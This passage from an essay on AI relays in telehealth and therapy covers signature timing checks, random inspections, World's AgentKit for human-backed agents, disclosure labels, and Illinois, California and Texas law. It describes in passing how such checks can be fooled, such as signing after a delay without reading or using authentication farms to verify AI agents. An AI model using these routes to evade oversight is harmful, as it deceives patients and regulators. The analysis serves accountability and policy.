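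Like a signature from the German card, a signature on each message would show that the clinician approved the text but not who wrote it. It could still make approval more deliberate. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that when AI agents ask for approval, a biometric check should link a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. If every reply required the doctor's fingerprint, software couldn't send messages to a patient while the doctor slept.

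The times of the signatures could also help show whether a doctor read the replies she signed. At 240 words a minute, she needs about 25 seconds to read a 100-word reply. If she signed 50 such replies at three-second intervals, she can't have read them. Checking the times would catch this kind of careless approval, but not a doctor who waits 25 seconds and then signs without reading.

Patients can also ask unexpected questions. This makes it somewhat harder for a doctor to read answers from a screen, especially on video, where she has to keep talking while the patient watches her eyes. It helps very little in a text chat, because the AI can answer unexpected questions as easily as any others. Even on a call, a language model with access to the conversation could have a suggestion ready by the time the doctor had said "Good question, let me think," and an honest doctor who pauses to think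 would look just as suspicious.

Unannounced inspections by the platform are more promising as a deterrent. Suppose the platform reviews a random 2% of consultations, and a reviewer recognises a relay half the time. Each relayed consultation then has a 1% chance of being caught. A doctor who relayed 1,000 of them would have a 0.99^1,000 chance of never being caught, or about one in 23,000. But she would relay about 100 consultations, on average, before she was caught, so inspection protects patients as a group much better than it protects the patient in a current consultation.

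Meeting in person adds the most, because the patient can see the doctor's hands and hear her answer without a screen in between, and the doctor can examine the eye herself instead of relying on a description. She can still consult software before or after the visit, as Hope's and Clarke's therapists did with their messages. Some doctors also openly use AI programs that listen to the visit and write the notes. *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a November 2026 review, lists authorship and accountability among the concerns that generative AI raises in general practice. An office visit is also impractical for someone who chose telehealth because the nearest clinic is three hours away.

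### Agents with a human behind them

A relay hides the AI, but a person can also delegate openly by authorising an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to act with a proof derived from their credential.

World released a test version of its delegation toolkit, AgentKit, in March 2026. A verified person can delegate their World ID to a program, which World calls a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World later opened the toolkit to ordinary users of agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained.

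Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes how to link an agent to a verified person. The owner visits an Orb once and registers a digital wallet in a list called AgentBook. The wallet serves as the agent's cryptographic key. Before each request, the agent signs a message that includes the site's address and a short expiry time, so nobody can reuse the message on another site or after it expires. The site checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

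The search company Exa uses this to ration free searches. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that the lookup gives Exa an anonymous ID for the human, which all the agents that person backs share. Each human gets 100 free requests a month for each of two services, whether they run one agent or 50, and Sybil resistance was designed to enforce this kind of limit.

The ID may reveal more than World's usual nullifiers. Every site consults the same AgentBook, so two sites that looked up the same wallet would presumably get the same ID and could compare their records. This is an inference from Exa's description, and World may offer protections that Exa doesn't mention.

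In October 2026, World extended agent verification to banks. The aim is to help businesses determine whether an agent represents an actual person, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that the package also includes liveness checks and cryptographic credentials.

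Ten days later, however, PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that the Royal Bank of Canada had decided to block customers' third-party agents from its online banking. A telehealth platform could similarly ban agents from contacting its patients, but it would still have to detect those that used a clinician's own account.

### "Backed by a human" and "is a human"

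According to Browserbase's documentation, AgentKit proves that "a real human is behind this agent". This is true in the sense that the agent is linked to a verified person, but that person may not be paying attention while the agent acts on its own.

If an AgentKit agent answered the patient with the red eye, the proof would support the same two claims as other anonymous personhood credentials: that a human enrolled, and that this person enrolled only once. The person who registered the agent's wallet, perhaps months ago, need not have read any of the conversation. A claim that a human wrote the replies would be openly false, since the software is supposed to do the work.

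An anonymous ID is enough for Exa, which only counts requests, and for a bank, which already knows its customer's name. But it gives a harmed patient nobody to name in a complaint. Authentication farms could also supply real people to complete verification on behalf of AI agents.

An agent would be more useful if a named, licensed clinician backed it. If Dr Osei authorised an agent to handle follow-up questions, she could sign a statement listing what it may discuss and when its authority ends. The patient's phone could check the signature against Dr Osei's licence credential. This would show who had taken responsibility for the agent, although no source describes a clinic that works this way.

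### Labels for patients

A single portal can now contain messages from several kinds of author. Many hospitals give their doctors AI drafts, and *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that patients use directly. A "human verified" badge would be misleading on most of these messages. The labels below are suggestions based on what a platform could know.

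| What happened | Possible label | What the platform would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| An agent replied by itself | "AI system. No person has read this reply. Dr Osei is responsible for it." | Who authorised the agent, and for what |
| Software wrote a draft and a clinician sent it | "Drafted by AI. Approved by Dr Osei at 2:12 p.m." | The draft, the final text and how long she had it open |
| A clinician sent a message without using the platform's AI | "Sent by Dr Osei" | Her signature on the text |

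The last label doesn't use the word "written" because the platform can't know whether she copied the text from another program. All three labels would also need to come with a way to reach a person.

A label saying that a clinician reviewed a message is reliable only if someone adds it after the review. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft that ends with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited" by a named person. The software added this notice before anyone had reviewed the draft. A clinician who sent the draft unread would be falsely stating that she had checked it.

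Labels may reduce patients' goodwill. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* says that patients should arguably know when AI has helped, but warns that telling them could affect their trust. Hope's and Declan's reactions suggest that finding out by accident affects trust more.

### What the law asks of clinicians

Illinois passed the strictest of the well-known rules in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars companies from offering AI therapy and limits how licensed therapists may use AI. Therapists may use it for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for supporting tasks, such as keeping notes, as long as they take full responsibility. Before recording or transcribing a session for AI to process, a therapist must give the client a written explanation and get the client's consent.

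Therapists in Illinois may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. They also may not let it produce treatment recommendations that they haven't reviewed and approved.

A full relay in therapy would clearly break this law. Declan's session would be a harder case if it had taken place in Illinois. His therapist could argue that he reviewed each suggestion when deciding whether to say it aloud. The state could answer that feeding a client's words into ChatGPT for advice is neither scheduling nor note-keeping, and that the client never agreed to it. The state seems to have the better argument, but it would first have to learn that the therapist had used ChatGPT, and Declan himself found out only because of a mistake with a screen.

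California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has generated a message about clinical matters, and to explain how to contact a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout a continuous chat or video.

California's AB 3030 doesn't require patients to be told that AI wrote a message if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. A doctor there could let software write every reply in a chat and never tell the patient, as long as the doctor reviewed each one before sending it.

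The exemption sensibly rewards clinics for having someone check the output, and it avoids putting notices on so many messages that patients stop reading the notices. But patients can't see whether the review took place. Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues could review the drafts, and still sent many faulty ones unchanged. An unlabelled message in California may come from a doctor, or from software whose output someone reviewed carefully or inattentively.

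Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients that they use it.

### Whether it matters who wrote the words

California's exemption reflects the serious view that patients need someone to be accountable for a message more than they need that person to have written it. Doctors have long used other people's words. A secretary types the letter, a trainee drafts the discharge summary, and the advice about eye drops comes from a leaflet. Patients don't feel deceived by this, because the doctor has adopted the words and takes responsibility for them. A doctor who reads an AI draft, agrees with it and signs it has arguably done the same.

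Some evidence suggests that handing the conversation to an AI can work. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version of Google's AMIE interviewed actors playing patients and drafted messages to them, which a supervising doctor had to approve. The supervisors accepted 93.3% of its messages, with or without edits. They saw no important reason to edit 55% of them, compared with 58.3% of messages by other doctors and 45% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

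But the supervisors also said they lacked flexible ways to contact the patient themselves. And a high acceptance rate doesn't prove the messages were right, because supervisors who overlook errors also accept most of what they see.

The argument from accountability depends on a reviewer who could have caught the mistake. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that final decisions should remain with humans, but warns that people who supervise software may gradually lose the skill to correct it. It also describes responsibility for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as legally and philosophically unresolved. A doctor who supervises trainees has done their job herself, but in 20 years, a doctor who has spent her whole career approving AI drafts may never have done the work she is checking.

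For the patient with the red eye, the accountability view is mostly right. The patient needs the correct drops, a warning about what would make the problem urgent, and a doctor who actually checks both and can lose her licence if she doesn't. Who chose the wording matters little, and the patient is better off if software drafts more complete instructions than a doctor would at the end of a long shift.

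This argument is much less convincing for therapy. Hope's therapist was accountable for the message about the dog, and nothing in Clarke's account suggests that it contained bad advice. But Hope had believed that her therapist wrote the comforting words herself, and a licensing board cannot remedy that.
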